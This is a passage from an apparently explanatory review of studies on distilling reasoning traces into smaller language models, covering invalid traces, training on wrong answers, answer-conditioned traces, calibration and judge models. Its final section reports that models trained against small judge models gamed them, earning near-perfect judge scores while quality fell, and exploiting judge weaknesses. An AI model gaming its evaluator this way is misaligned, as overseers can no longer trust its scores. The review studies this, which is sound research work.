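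Oddly, in the MARCO results, students trained to quote the wrong facts quoted the right ones more often than students trained on the right facts (52.5% compared with 40.6% for Qwen). Either the incorrect traces were less wrong than intended or the measure of trace accuracy is unreliable on this dataset.

### Traces that a program can check

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* used problems that models do need the trace to solve. The problems come from iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school math problems. A typical problem is to calculate how many organs a salt marsh contains, given the number of manatees in each marsh and facts about their organs. Each sentence of the trace works out one quantity. The generator records which quantities each step depends on, so a program can check both the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities.

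The researchers trained small models from scratch, with no teacher, on problems that take up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. Some models learned from clean traces. Others learned from traces with the words in their opening sentences shuffled, traces from other problems, or answers alone.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
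| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so on the longer problems only the models trained on clean or partly shuffled traces had learned much. On problems with 23 operations, training on clean traces raised the score by 40 points.

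The researchers stress that the model trained on other problems' traces still got 82% right within the range it had trained on, but the model with no traces got 88%, so these traces lowered accuracy. The models trained on shuffled traces learned to write a jumbled block followed by well-formed sentences, and none of their traces passed the checker. Still, the jumbled block in the training traces contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of each trace was sound, so a trace can fail a strict test of validity and still contain most of a good derivation.

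Clean training didn't guarantee clean traces either. Among the clean model's correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, so their mistakes could be found only by comparing them with the problem. Some of the mistakes were mild. For example, a step fails the check if it uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity happens to have the right value. The arithmetic also allows only 23 possible answers, so some wrong derivations will have reached the right answer by luck.

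In both studies, a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct trace, at least once problems are harder than those in training. Their results seem to conflict on whether correct traces improve accuracy, most likely because the tasks differ in how much they require the trace. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on questions that mostly depend on finding one to three facts in a passage, so a student could learn to ignore the false trace and answer from the passage. A small model apparently can't do 20 operations without writing down intermediate results. On iGSM problems with four operations or fewer, even the models trained on other problems' traces answered nearly everything correctly, which resembles the bAbI results. But the studies also differ in pretraining, model size and how they made traces wrong, so this explanation remains untested.

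### Wrong answers and scrambled steps

In ordinary distillation, a wrong trace usually ends in a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B generate 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained some student models only on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and others only on the 25,778 with wrong answers. On average, the students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. Their improvement from training was 94.7% as large, which is a more informative comparison because it excludes what the students could already do.

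After learning from wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B's base model improved from 13.1% to 34.6% accuracy on the training problems themselves, so it had not simply memorised the mistakes. Learning from right solutions raised its accuracy to 36.4%. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter student improved about as much from 444 problems it could already solve as from 3,000 random ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches ways of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation.

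One slip can lead an almost entirely sound solution to a wrong answer, so this experiment doesn't show that students can learn from bad reasoning. The wrong solutions also presumably came more often from hard problems, which may be better training material.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged the traces more severely in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

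| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and its content has little effect. The claim about structure is well supported, because shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit. The claim about content is too strong, given the results when every digit was random. Even wrong final answers reduced the improvement by a third, although most of that loss comes from three problems on the 30-problem AIME. A student model seems to learn despite many local errors in a trace as long as enough of the derivation remains, which fits the iGSM results with shuffled sentences.

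### Right answers written backwards

A trace can also reach the correct answer and still be harmful as training data. When a teacher model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes give it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared such traces with ones written without seeing the answer. They had Qwen3-8B write both kinds for the same 935 mathematics problems, discarded every trace with a wrong answer, and trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on each kind.

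The copy trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark, about the same as before training. The copy trained on traces written towards a known answer scored 78.9%. Their scores on AIME problems were 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The traces written towards a known answer were shorter, but cutting the ordinary traces to the same length left the score at 95.0%, so length doesn't explain the loss.

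Most of the damage came from the instruction, not from seeing the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the student scored 90.7%. Students trained only on traces that stated the answer in their first fifth scored 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for students trained on the rest. The students learned to state an answer early, and on 7.4% of problems they failed to produce any answer within the length limit, compared with 0.4% for students trained on ordinary traces. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, where the student picks an option instead of deriving a result.

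A model that already has the answer tends to justify it rather than derive it. A student model trained on these traces learns to write justifications, but on a new problem it has no answer to start from. This complicates the idea that faithfulness matters least in distillation.

### What readers get from these traces

The traces that work best for training may not suit other people and models that might also read them. Bhambri and colleagues also trained student models on DeepSeek-R1's traces for the questions about time, on summaries of those traces, and on explanations of them. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-built correct traces gave the lowest.

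The researchers then showed each of 100 participants five examples of one type of trace. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion. R1's traces scored 3.31, the summaries 4.53, the explanations 4.29 and the rule-built traces 4.86. Participants also found R1's traces the most mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31 for the rule-built ones. Length probably accounts for much of this, since a rule-built trace has only two steps. The ratings measure plausibility, so they don't show which traces were faithful. But they suggest that a developer who needs both an effective training set and a readable explanation should write two separate texts.

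A student's traces can also become less accurate as its answers improve. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B learned from DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. Its accuracy, measured on the most common of 64 answers, rose from 74.7% to 84.4% after training. But a judge model that checked one step at a time found errors in 50.3% of the student's steps after training, up from 30.6% before, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. A clinician who checked 150 steps without knowing their source found the same order, with error rates of 27.4% before training, 40.7% after, and 2.4% for the teacher.

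Keeping only traces with correct answers would not solve this. On questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that checking whether the student chose the right option verifies few of the medical claims in a trace, so a capable student can learn the teacher's style without the knowledge behind it. The measured error rate depends on the judge, but it increased with every judge they tried.

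The effect was smaller for larger students and didn't appear on a set of short science questions. Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy, improved in both its answers and its steps. Still, if a developer trains the next model on the student's traces, filtering them by answer will pass on many of the new errors.

### Accuracy and confidence after training on rationales

Training on rationales makes answers worse in some tasks. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with and without GPT-3.5 rationales that had led to correct answers. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 datasets, mostly ones that involve little calculation, such as sorting news by topic, but raised it by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets.

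When the researchers replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to roughly the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the rationales' content. In 100 cases where only the model trained on rationales was wrong, 57% of its rationales were illogical, 18% missed the point and 23% restated the question. One rationale, for a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference, focused on the company's decisions, and the model labeled the item business instead of technology.

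Zhu and colleagues also measured reliability, by which they mean calibration: whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

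Suppose 60% of the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and the other 40% have a confidence and accuracy of 0.5. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Fine-tuning usually makes calibration worse, and training on rationales reduced this effect on 12 of the 18 datasets. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, calibration error was 0.612 after training on answers alone and 0.057 after training on rationales. Across datasets, the changes in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97, and Zhu and colleagues attribute both changes to task difficulty. The correlation may also come partly from how calibration is measured. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time has a confidence near 1, so its calibration error is close to its error rate and falls as accuracy rises.

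LLaMA-2-7B is an old model, and most of these tests used the same kind of question for training and evaluation. The benefit of traces may appear on other kinds of questions. In *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-8B on the answers to one set of multi-step questions raised its accuracy on that set from 34.2% to 56.2% but lowered it on a different set from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on the model's own traces that had reached right answers gave 42.6% on the first set and 52.1% on the second.

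The best results, 58.4% and 68.6%, came after a second model revised the traces against the evidence and a frozen copy of the student helped select them. This suggests that better traces make better training data. But the revision changed the traces' wording and organisation as well as their accuracy, and the researchers also gave the final answer extra weight in training, so they can't attribute the gain to correctness alone.

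### Distilling a judge's reasoning

A judge model can be a student too. The order of critique and verdict affects how well an existing judge works, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked what a judge should learn from. GPT-OSS-120B served as the reference judge and gave about 164,000 responses a score from 0 to 9. Some small Qwen3 judges learned to predict only the scores. Others learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as well, and then had further reinforcement learning with the reward

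reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

so a prediction that is off by 3 points earns about 0.89. The researchers used each judge to train three other models and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

Models trained with judges that had learned from scores alone came to earn nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When the judges were trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the models' scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without GPT-OSS-120B's traces, failed in the same way as the score-only judges, so writing out reasoning was not enough by itself. Judges trained on traces averaging 982 tokens also gave better results than those trained on shorter traces of 200 or 43 tokens.

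An ordinary test of agreement would have missed most of this. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained only on scores but given grading guidelines from GPT-OSS-120B reached an agreement of 89.7 with that model, where 100 is perfect. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on the reasoning reached 89.3. The models trained by the first judge still failed. The small judges evidently learned something from the reasoning that the scores and guidelines did not provide. Liu and colleagues did not try incorrect reasoning, so it is unclear how accurate the reasoning had to be.

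However, the models trained with reasoning judges got their high scores largely by exploiting weaknesses in judge models, including one that wasn't used in their training. GPT-OSS-120B's rising scores are therefore good evidence that the small judges had learned to imitate it, but not that the responses had improved.
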